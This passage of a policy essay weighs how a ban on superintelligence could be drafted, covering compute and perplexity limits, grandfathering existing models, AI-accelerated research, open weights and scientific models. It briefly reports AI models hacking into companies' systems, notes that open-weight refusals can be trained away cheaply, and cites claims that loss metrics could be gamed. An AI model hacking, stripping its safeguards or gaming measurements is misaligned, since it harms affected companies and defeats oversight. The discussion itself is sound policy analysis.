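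Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute requirement about 7.2-fold on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The limits could stay where they are if the research restrictions in MIRI's agreement held, but those restrictions would not prevent progress before the agreement took effect.

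The agency could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits, but that would also restrict more narrow models. Suppose it cut the ban's limit to a third of its previous level each year to keep up with progress in language models. After three years the limit would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and a new model the size of AlphaFold 3 would be roughly at the limit. Some of the better algorithms would also help biologists, but the computing power needed to train their models might not fall as quickly. A limit that tracked the danger from general systems more closely would therefore require exemptions for a larger number of narrow systems.

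A company can also build a more capable model with less training compute than its previous one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on doing more post-training on a smaller model.

Some people see the Anthropic figures as a serious problem for any agreement based on compute. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include post-training, and worries that unmonitored hardware may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if it isn't already. A commenter points out in reply that the figures cover only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. The worry also looks premature for MIRI's version, because the 16 permitted chips would need about 200 years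 to perform 10^26 FLOP and about 20 years for a run one-tenth as large. But "less than 10^26" could mean much less, and Anthropic has not published exact totals.

### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the abilities of modern AI come from training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Developers should therefore compare models by how well they predict text that they have not seen. Perplexity measures this. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and its average error over N tokens is

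log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given the tokens before it)

Engineers also call this the pretraining loss when they measure it on a model that has finished pretraining. Lower values are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards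 before each step up. This plan would pace AI development rather than ban superintelligence, but a ban could use the same measure.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when a better algorithm produces a better predictor from the same number of operations. Perplexity is harder to know in advance than compute, although developers can usually forecast it from smaller training runs.

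Companies split text into tokens differently, so comparing their models' error per token takes some care. Suppose a model's total error on a word is 2. The average error per token is 2 if the word is one token but 1 if it is two, with no difference in skill. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Measuring error per character would fix most of this, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference isn't hard.

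The omission of reinforcement learning is much harder to fix. This second stage of training adjusts a model's weights according to how well it does on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

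凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He adds that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where the risk of a model departing from human intentions may be greater.

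OpenAI's own data support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the proposal, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. But anyone who used both models would have noticed the difference between them. The second objection is more disputed. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, though a developer could easily sabotage it. Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

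### A model that has seen only proteins

A compute limit covers a protein model just as it covers a chatbot, but text perplexity doesn't really apply to a model that has seen only proteins. The standard one-letter codes for the 20 amino acids omit B, J, O, U, X and Z, so a model that knows only those codes cannot spell words such as "you" or predict newspaper text. A regulator could measure its error on proteins instead, but the result would not be comparable with a score on text. Guessing at random among the four letters of DNA, which Evo 2 reads, gives a log-perplexity of only 1.39, while guessing among a language model's 200,000 tokens gives 12.2. A log-perplexity limit of 0.7 for text therefore has no obvious meaning for proteins or DNA.

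A rule based on text perplexity would therefore exempt protein and DNA models automatically, however large they became. It would probably exempt some narrow text models too, since a model trained only on radiology reports would predict novels and computer code badly. The rule tests breadth better than counting operations does, but it would also exempt an extremely dangerous biological model, and perhaps a fairly general robot controller that had learned from video and touch.

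A drafter could combine the two measures by keeping the compute limit and raising it for models that are bad at predicting general text. But developers would then benefit from a bad score, which would strengthen Kaplan's objection about gaming. It may be safer to base the higher limit on the training data. MIRI's later draft already requires developers to show the agency all of the data for a monitored run, so the higher limit could apply when the data contain no ordinary language or code. Even this rule would have to allow some language, because EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 partly on keywords that describe what proteins do.

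## What would happen to the general-purpose models already in use?

A limit on training compute applies to future models, but a ban also has to set the legal status of the general-purpose language models already in use. These models are not narrow, and few people would call them superintelligent, so a promise to ban superintelligence and keep narrow AI doesn't settle what happens to them. Allowing systems that predate a ban to stay in use is called grandfathering.

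Drafters can let people keep running existing models but stop developers from improving them much, as MIRI proposes. They can leave existing models alone and require a regulator's approval for successors. Or they can define the forbidden systems so broadly that existing models become illegal too. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) explicitly takes the second approach, and a critic argues that it also takes the third.

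### Freezing and pausing

Scher and colleagues want to preserve "access to current, safe AI applications", so their agreement permits inference on existing models. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, first checking whether the chips are running old models or training new ones. Developers could still adjust old models, within the cap on further training. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' notes could keep using it, but would not get a much better one during the halt, which the drafters think might last for decades.

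The pause in S. 5493 would probably be shorter. Roll Call reports that once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place, developers would have to submit their plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The hospital could keep using its current chatbot and might eventually get a better one.

With only a pause, companies could use their existing models to do research for the next ones, then start the first approved training run with better methods than they had when the pause began. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to prevent this. In S. 5493, the ban on precursor characteristics would have to prevent it, and that ban is also the part of the bill that threatens existing models.

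### Does S. 5493 outlaw today's models?

In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. Schlangen's argument relies on the press release for the bill, in which Sanders and Casar wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor characteristics, and a system with any one of those characteristics would be illegal.

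A press release doesn't prove what a model can do, and a judge might treat the remark about automating research as campaign talk. The remark about hacking is harder to dismiss. In its 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. A prosecutor could prove that a model has the capacity to hack by showing that it has already done so, without arguing about how much research a system must do before it counts as automating research.

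Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems dates from 23 September, two months before Schlangen's article, so it was not a response to the article. The two are consistent, because weather models and most medical software could stay legal even if the bill banned every leading chatbot.

The structure of the bill gives the sponsors a better defence. Courts usually try to read a statute so that no part of it is pointless, and if the bill banned all the leading models at once, there would be less reason to pause work on their successors and set up a department to approve them. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also say the department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence and, separately, the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. This suggests that the sponsors expected companies to repair existing models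 and keep them.

That defence is only partly convincing. Even on Schlangen's reading, the pause would still matter for large models that have none of the six characteristics. But press accounts of the bill mention no grace period for repairs, so a company could be in illegal possession of its own model on the first day. The repairs might also be difficult, because a model that is good at finding and fixing security flaws has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

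Schlangen therefore seems to be right about the text, although prosecutors seem unlikely to charge every AI company at once. Some supporters of a ban might not mind. If today's models break into computers, there is a case for outlawing the worst of them, but the sponsors would then have to defend banning products that people already use. To avoid that, they could exempt models released before a certain date or give companies a fixed period to remove the listed capabilities.

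According to Axios, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Even Astra might have counted as superintelligence under the looser wording from that day, but the stricter definition in the introduced bill makes this much less likely.

### Do existing models speed up AI research?

Whether existing models can automate or accelerate AI research matters for both the freeze and S. 5493. Several AI companies have published figures on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

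The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

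Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research overall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality. OpenAI likewise cautioned in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures.

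METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

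METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, so without AI the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

These numbers are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than open-ended research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the reasoning.

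The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. Even the lowest estimate is above 1, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### A narrower ban on self-improvement

The day after METR published its assessment, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. Reason reports that in an interview released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" against RSI an important priority for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. A smaller alternative could be useful because the full bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press'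 *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026).

Whether a skinny bill would leave ordinary chatbots alone depends on how it defines "recursive self-improvement", and nobody has published that definition. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. Schlangen found that S. 5493 uses the term only once and never defines it. The closest it comes is the first precursor characteristic, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If the skinny bill copied that language, the leading models would be in as much legal trouble as under the full bill.

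Banning AI-driven self-improvement, rather than models capable of it, would disrupt existing users much less. Such a ban would be hard to apply, though, because AI companies also use their coding agents for ordinary engineering. Fixing a slow database is probably not self-improvement, but it might be if the database holds training data. Lorica is right that regulators still have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

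Congress could also limit how fast a company's AI may improve instead of defining the activity. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a company crosses it when its AI is improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

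If experts with this much information disagree, a court would struggle to decide. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers everything from a small improvement to a clear violation, and most of the evidence that could narrow it is confidential. A speed limit might work as a trigger for inspections, where a mistake does less harm, but it would be a poor basis for prison sentences.

### How much risk would a freeze keep?

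MIRI's drafters wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence through inference alone. That was reasonable at the time, because METR had found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. However, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that suggest more recent tools speed these developers up.

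The same judgement is hard to defend for the leading models of late 2026. An agent writes training code or analyses an experiment by inference, with no change to its weights. If METR's assessment is even roughly right, inference on existing models is already helping Anthropic build better ones.

A freeze could still work. METR studied a company that could put a new idea straight into an experiment or a large training run. Under MIRI's agreement, the large runs would be illegal and so would much of the research. A frozen model could suggest a better training method, but somebody would still need chips to test it, and many more to train a powerful successor.

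Newer evidence suggests that cheating would be easier than the drafters assumed in 2025. In a little over four years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would need little enough compute to be trained without approval, at the usual estimate of algorithmic progress. If a secret project with frozen models could make progress at twice that pace, it would need only about two years. This is probably too pessimistic, because a secret project would have far less hardware for experiments than Anthropic does. But it would also need fewer people, because agents could replace research assistants. That would leave fewer people who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues rely partly on both to detect forbidden research.

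Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone creates AI that can automate AI research, and they concede that further advances could make their plan less effective.

### The cut-off date

A freeze keeps the strongest models that exist when it starts, however far they are above the training limits. The date therefore matters more for the remaining risk than the exact limit for new models does. Figures in the newsletter Understanding AI, based on METR's measurements, show how quickly the stakes rise. They give the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. (METR normally uses the length at which a model succeeds about half the time, so these are not tasks that the model does reliably.)

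| Start of the freeze | Leading model it would keep | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

Between August 2025, when MIRI's drafters made their judgement, and February 2026, the task length quadrupled. All of these models are now well behind the best. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate would presumably leave in use models far more capable than any in the table, even if its text never changed.

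Risk doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete, and most people who use a stronger chatbot will do nothing alarming with it. But some thresholds matter a great deal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A freeze on that date might have been fairly safe, but there is no guarantee that a freeze a year later would be.

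Drafters also have to decide what "existing" means. Mowshowitz emphasises that AI companies have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. If the cut-off depended on when a developer finished training, the freeze would protect models that the public has never used. If it depended on public release, companies would have a reason to rush out their internal models before the deadline, perhaps with less safety testing.

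A ban could instead set the cut-off in the past, for example on the day that negotiations began, so that companies could not rush to release models before it. But they would then have to withdraw any model released between that date and the start of the ban, which would annoy the people and businesses that had come to depend on it. A rule could limit the disruption by applying the earlier date only to models above a certain level of capability, but somebody would have to test the models first.

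### Weights that anyone can download

Governments could withdraw a model only if its developer still controls it. When a company runs a model on its own servers, customers send in requests and never receive the weights. A regulator can order the company to switch the model off, restrict who may use it or remove a dangerous ability, and the change reaches all legitimate customers at once.

An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. Its developer can delete the original but not the copies that people have already saved. Nobody has a complete list of those copies, and they work without an internet connection. They can also be fairly small. The weights of gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a single H100 chip. DeepSeek-R1 is roughly ten times larger but would still fit on the 16 chips that MIRI's agreement lets people keep without monitoring.

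Scher and colleagues name both models as examples of systems trained at a scale only slightly above their ban's threshold. Running them would remain legal under the freeze, so people who have already downloaded them would not become criminals. S. 5493, however, prohibits possession, so if a court found that an open model had one precursor characteristic, a student with an old copy on a hard drive could be breaking the law. Prosecutors would probably ignore the student, but the rule would be very hard to enforce against people who wanted to hide their copies.

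Open models are also hard to freeze in the ordinary sense. Developers train chatbots to refuse some dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb, training it on 10 million tokens of examples would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 chips could do that in a few minutes. Real training would be slower, but it would still be tiny compared with the cap on further training, and no inspector would see it.

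Governments could still take down public copies, stop cloud companies from offering an open model and track large collections of chips. These measures would make the model less convenient to use on a large scale, which matters if the worry is thousands of agents doing AI research at once. They would do much less to stop one person who needs a single copy. For open models, the release date therefore matters more than the date a ban begins, and a government that waits for the treaty before restricting new releases may be too late.

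## Do scientific models stay narrow as they grow?

Freezing general-purpose models would do little harm to science if narrow models could do the same work. This would require protein and genome models to stay narrow as developers make them bigger, and scientists to manage without better general-purpose models.

People who doubt that scientific models will stay narrow may think that a model trained on one kind of data will eventually gain abilities outside its field, as language models learned to translate and program by predicting text. Or they may expect developers to widen the model on purpose by adding language or other data. A regulator could address deliberate widening with rules about training data, but those rules would not help if a large enough protein model became general by itself.

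### How protein and genome models learn

ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, learned by filling in blanks. Its developers hid random amino acids in a protein's sequence, and the model guessed them from the rest. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* gives the quantity that this training minimises:

L = E [ Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible part of x), summed over the hidden positions i ]

Here x is a protein sequence, xᵢ is the correct amino acid at position i, and E is the average over many proteins. This is much like the log-perplexity of a language model, except that the model's input also includes the amino acids after each blank. The training data contained about 65 million different sequences.

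ESM3 also learned from masked sequences. Evo 2 works more like a chatbot, because it predicts the next letter of DNA from the letters before it. It trained on more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, and can process sequences up to a million letters long.

Their inputs and outputs limit what these models can do. For each blank in a sequence, a protein model gives a probability for each amino acid, and nobody can use those probabilities to write an email or book a flight. But a limited alphabet alone isn't a strong barrier. There are 256 possible strings of four DNA letters, enough to give every character on a keyboard its own code, so an engineer could write English as DNA and feed it to Evo 2.

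The result would almost certainly be nonsense, because genomes contain no information about what English words mean. The engineer would first have to deliberately widen the model by training it on a huge amount of encoded English. Language models became general because people write about nearly everything. Protein sequences contain a lot of information about evolution and chemistry but none about tax law, no matter how many of them a model is trained on.

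### What the biology models learned without being taught

Large biology models gain abilities that their developers never trained directly. ESM3 generated a new version of green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that this version shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known relative but still fluoresced in the laboratory.

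Evo 2 can help predict the effects of mutations, although it was trained only to predict DNA letters. The usual method compares the probabilities a model gives to the original and mutated sequences. A mutation that makes a gene's sequence very unlikely often damages the gene. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* suggests using such predictions to breed disease-resistant crops.

The first Evo model also learned how genes relate to their neighbours. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave it parts of well-known bacterial genes to complete. They then prompted it with the DNA around a gene. Bacteria tend to keep genes with related functions close together, so this DNA hints at what kind of gene the model should write.

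All of these abilities are biological, which supports the view that protein and genome models stay within biology. Biology is a wide field, however, and Evo 2 can be useful to plant breeders and medical researchers, and possibly to people who want to cause harm.

Adding more kinds of biological data doesn't always improve a model, even on biological tasks. ESM3 was trained on protein structures as well as sequences, but *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* found that ESM2's groupings of related proteins agreed with conventional evolutionary models more often than ESM3's did.

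#### Do larger protein models keep improving?

Many researchers test protein models on ProteinGym, a collection of experiments in which biologists mutated proteins and measured how well each version worked. A model ranks the mutations from best to worst, and the score is the correlation between its ranking and the measured one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

*RITA* (2022) tested a family of protein models on 87 of these experiments and found that larger models did better. The average score rose from 0.33 for the smallest to 0.39 for the largest, with most of the improvement coming from the first increase in size. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) also found diminishing returns. Measured by perplexity, its model with 35 million parameters filled in blanks in protein sequences about as well as models with 15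 billion and 100 billion. But models that fill in blanks equally well aren't necessarily equally good at ranking mutations.

More recent results don't show that size has stopped helping. *ProtLingo* (2026), a compact protein model, beat a 150-million-parameter version of ESM2 on ProteinGym, but larger models of the ordinary design still generally scored highest in the same comparison.

For drafters, these results matter mainly because they help show how much a size limit would harm protein science. If the returns from scaling diminish quickly, a limit that stops the next ESM3 would do little damage. None of these tests could detect a protein model becoming general, because they contain only biological questions. The argument that it won't become general rests on what the training data contain, which seems to me a much better reason than a benchmark score.

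### Scientific models built on language models

Developers are already making scientific models broader on purpose. To build a model for biology, for example, they can start with a general language model that has already learned a lot of biology from text, then train it further on scientific data.

*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) announces one such model, C2S-Scale, which Google developed with Yale University to analyse single cells. It has 27 billion parameters and is built on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models.

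Biologists can measure how active each gene in a cell is, which produces a long table of numbers. Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* explains how the developers turned these tables into text that a language model can read. They listed the names of a cell's genes from most to least active to form a "cell sentence". This discards the exact measurements, but it lets the model combine data about cells with what scientists have written about the same genes.

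The team used C2S-Scale to search for drugs that would help the immune system detect tumours. The model predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make cells display more of the protein fragments that immune cells inspect, but mainly in the presence of interferon, an immune signal. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* reports that experiments confirmed this in human cell models that were not in the training data. A result in cell models is far from a treatment, but it is the kind of discovery that campaigners for a ban promise to protect.

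TxGemma, another Google project, applies the same idea to drug development. Its developers trained Gemma-2 on instructions about therapeutic tasks. According to *TxGemma* (2025), the models make predictions, and some versions can also explain them in conversation. The developers then put TxGemma inside an agent that works through multi-step problems.

These models begin as general models, and extra training on cells or drugs can remove some of their earlier abilities but not all of them, so their purpose alone doesn't make them narrow. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, compares general models with models trained heavily on formal proofs. The specialised models often failed to follow instructions about how to structure an answer and tried to solve the whole problem in one block. Heavy specialisation can evidently make a language model less flexible, but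 it doesn't necessarily make the model narrow enough to exempt.

### Mathematics: from specialised provers to general models

Mathematics is a good test of whether science needs general systems, because developers have tried both narrow and general systems on the same problems. Most of the historical examples in the table come from Liu (2026), *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics competition for school students. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems.

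| Date | Result | System | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems | AlphaGeometry | Specialised |
| July 2024 | Silver-medal level at the IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal level at the IMO | An experimental OpenAI model; Google's Gemini Deep Think | General |
| January 2026 | Several Erdős problems | GPT-5.2 Pro for the proofs, Aristotle for formal versions | General, then specialised |
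| May 2026 | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | An internal OpenAI model | General |
| July 2026 | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable 5 with a mathematician | General |
| September 2026 | Breakdown of smooth flow in the Navier–Stokes equations with a force term | Many agents running an internal OpenAI model | Probably general |
| October 2026 | 372 groups of results | An internal OpenAI model | Probably general |
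| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Claude with a mathematician | General |

AlphaGeometry combined a language model, which suggested additions to a diagram, with a program that worked out what followed logically from them. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Neither could do much outside mathematics, so a ban on general systems could have exempted both.

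Specialised systems were still competitive at the 2025 Olympiad. OpenAI's general model and Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems, with proofs written in ordinary language. Harmonic's Aristotle system also reached gold-medal level, using a model trained to search for formal proofs (*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, 2026).

General models then moved ahead in research. Erdős had conjectured that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for nearly 80 years when an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) says the model was a new general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The disproof applied ideas from algebraic number theory to plane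 geometry, so a system that knew only geometry would have been unlikely to find it.

The type of system behind the September and October results is less certain. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model" that the company wants to release, which suggests a general system. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company tried the model on about 4,000 problems and got results on roughly 9% of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of those results.

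General models have also taken over some of the formal checking work. In January, a specialised system wrote and verified the Lean proofs for the Erdős problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

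People still contributed to some of the most famous results. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Lean version has about 17 million lines. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

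#### Is the advantage due to generality?

Famous proofs are a biased sample, because companies choose which problems to try and which successes to announce. Benchmarks allow a fairer comparison, but in formal mathematics, benchmarks from different dates support different conclusions.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (March 2026) found that general reasoning models did much worse than specialised provers when each had 32 attempts at a problem. It concluded that skill at formal proofs doesn't readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability.

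By September, general models had overtaken specialised provers on *ProofGap* (2026), which tests whether models can fill individual gaps in a proof. The weakest general model filled 65% of the gaps within eight attempts, while the best specialised prover filled 40%. When the models had to write whole proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 clearly beat the specialised provers, but two open-weight general models did not.

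The best evidence comes from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta, 2026), which puts general models into a simple loop. The model edits a proof, the proof checker Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again until the proof passes or the money runs out. Between rounds, a language model summarises the progress and the failed ideas. The model gets no plan for dividing up the problem.

One of their tests contains 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled. AlphaProof had proved 50 of them in Lean. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight general model, also proved 50 in the loop with an estimated budget of less than $0.30 per problem, and 64 with a budget of $4.89. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78, as well as all six problems from the 2026 IMO.

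The change between March and October may be partly due to the loop, which lets a model respond to Lean's errors. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the general models in the LongCat comparison, solved seven of the twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates when Moalla and colleagues ran it in such a loop. Newer models matter too, because GPT-5.2 solved all twelve in the same loop.

These comparisons don't prove that the general models did better because of their broad training. Companies have spent far more on general models than on provers, and one of the specialised models in ProofGap has only about 7 billion parameters. A mathematics-only model with the budget of GPT-6 might do just as well. But to learn from a century of research papers, it would have to read a great deal of English, and a model that reads and reasons well in English is hard to describe as narrow. A system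 that works only in Lean would be much easier to exempt, but it couldn't learn directly from most of the mathematics people have written.

### Single-cell biology: the hybrids lead

Biology has no clear equivalent of the change in mathematics. In a recent comparison on single-cell analysis, C2S-Scale's developers report that it surpassed both specialised models of cells and general-purpose models. TxGemma's developers report that it matched or surpassed both specialised and general-purpose models on a wide range of tasks in drug development.

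In these fields, the best results came from a general model with further training on scientific data. It outperformed chatbots without that training, which fits the idea that text about cells is no substitute for data from them. It also outperformed the specialised models, which had been the natural candidates for an exemption.

I would not rely heavily on the size of this advantage, because Google's researchers were comparing their own models with other people's and the general models they tested are now at least a year old. The leading chatbots have improved a lot since then and may have caught up with C2S-Scale, or biologists may have built better specialised models. The comparison still shows that combining a general model with biological data was already useful in 2025.

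### What a ban on general systems would cost science

A ban would do little harm to models of protein structures and genomes, because developers can build them without a general language model. The main harm would come from a compute limit, which would delay the largest of these models.

How much a ban would hinder cell biology and drug development depends on whether researchers can keep adapting old language models. Under MIRI's cap on further training, they could train a model the size of C2S-Scale on roughly 620 billion more tokens, which is probably ample for most laboratories, but they would have to start from today's Gemma. They also couldn't use an exemption for models whose training data contain no ordinary language, because C2S-Scale deliberately turns its data into language.

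Mathematicians would lose the most, and how much depends on the kind of ban. Under a freeze, they could keep using existing general models and get more from them by using more compute at inference. In one successful attempt, the loop at Meta went through 1,123 rounds of reflection with no change to the model's weights. If a ban outlawed today's leading models, mathematicians would have to return to specialised provers. The gap between AlphaProof's 50 problems and GPT-5.6 Sol's 78 gives a rough idea of the loss, but it leaves out the harder work of finding new ideas.

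A supporter of a ban could reply, with some justification, that society can wait for theorems. Almost every mathematician already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and it will take months to learn anything from 17 million lines of code. Slowing the search for cancer drugs would be harder to defend, but so far the evidence that such research needs the most powerful general models is much weaker than it is for mathematics.

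The harder problem is that the mathematical ability may be part of the danger. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who compared the Riemann proof to a private company producing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Williams also considers the opposite view, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Even if that view is right, coding is the ability AI companies need to automate their own research, so the models that help mathematicians most would still be among the hardest to exempt.

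A regulator could try to keep the benefit by letting a company run a general model behind a service that accepts only Lean statements and returns only Lean proofs. Users wouldn't have to trust the model, because Lean would check its proofs, but they would still have to write the statements correctly. Moalla and colleagues' system disproved a Lean statement of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because someone had left out a condition. The restriction would also apply only to the service, so the company could still give the general model other inputs, tools and goals.

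## Can a tool be kept from becoming an agent?

A company that sells a general model as a proof-writing tool could put the same model into an agent the next day. Any rule that permits tools and bans agents has to account for this. People have argued since 2012 about whether very capable AI could stay a tool.

### Leaving out the last step

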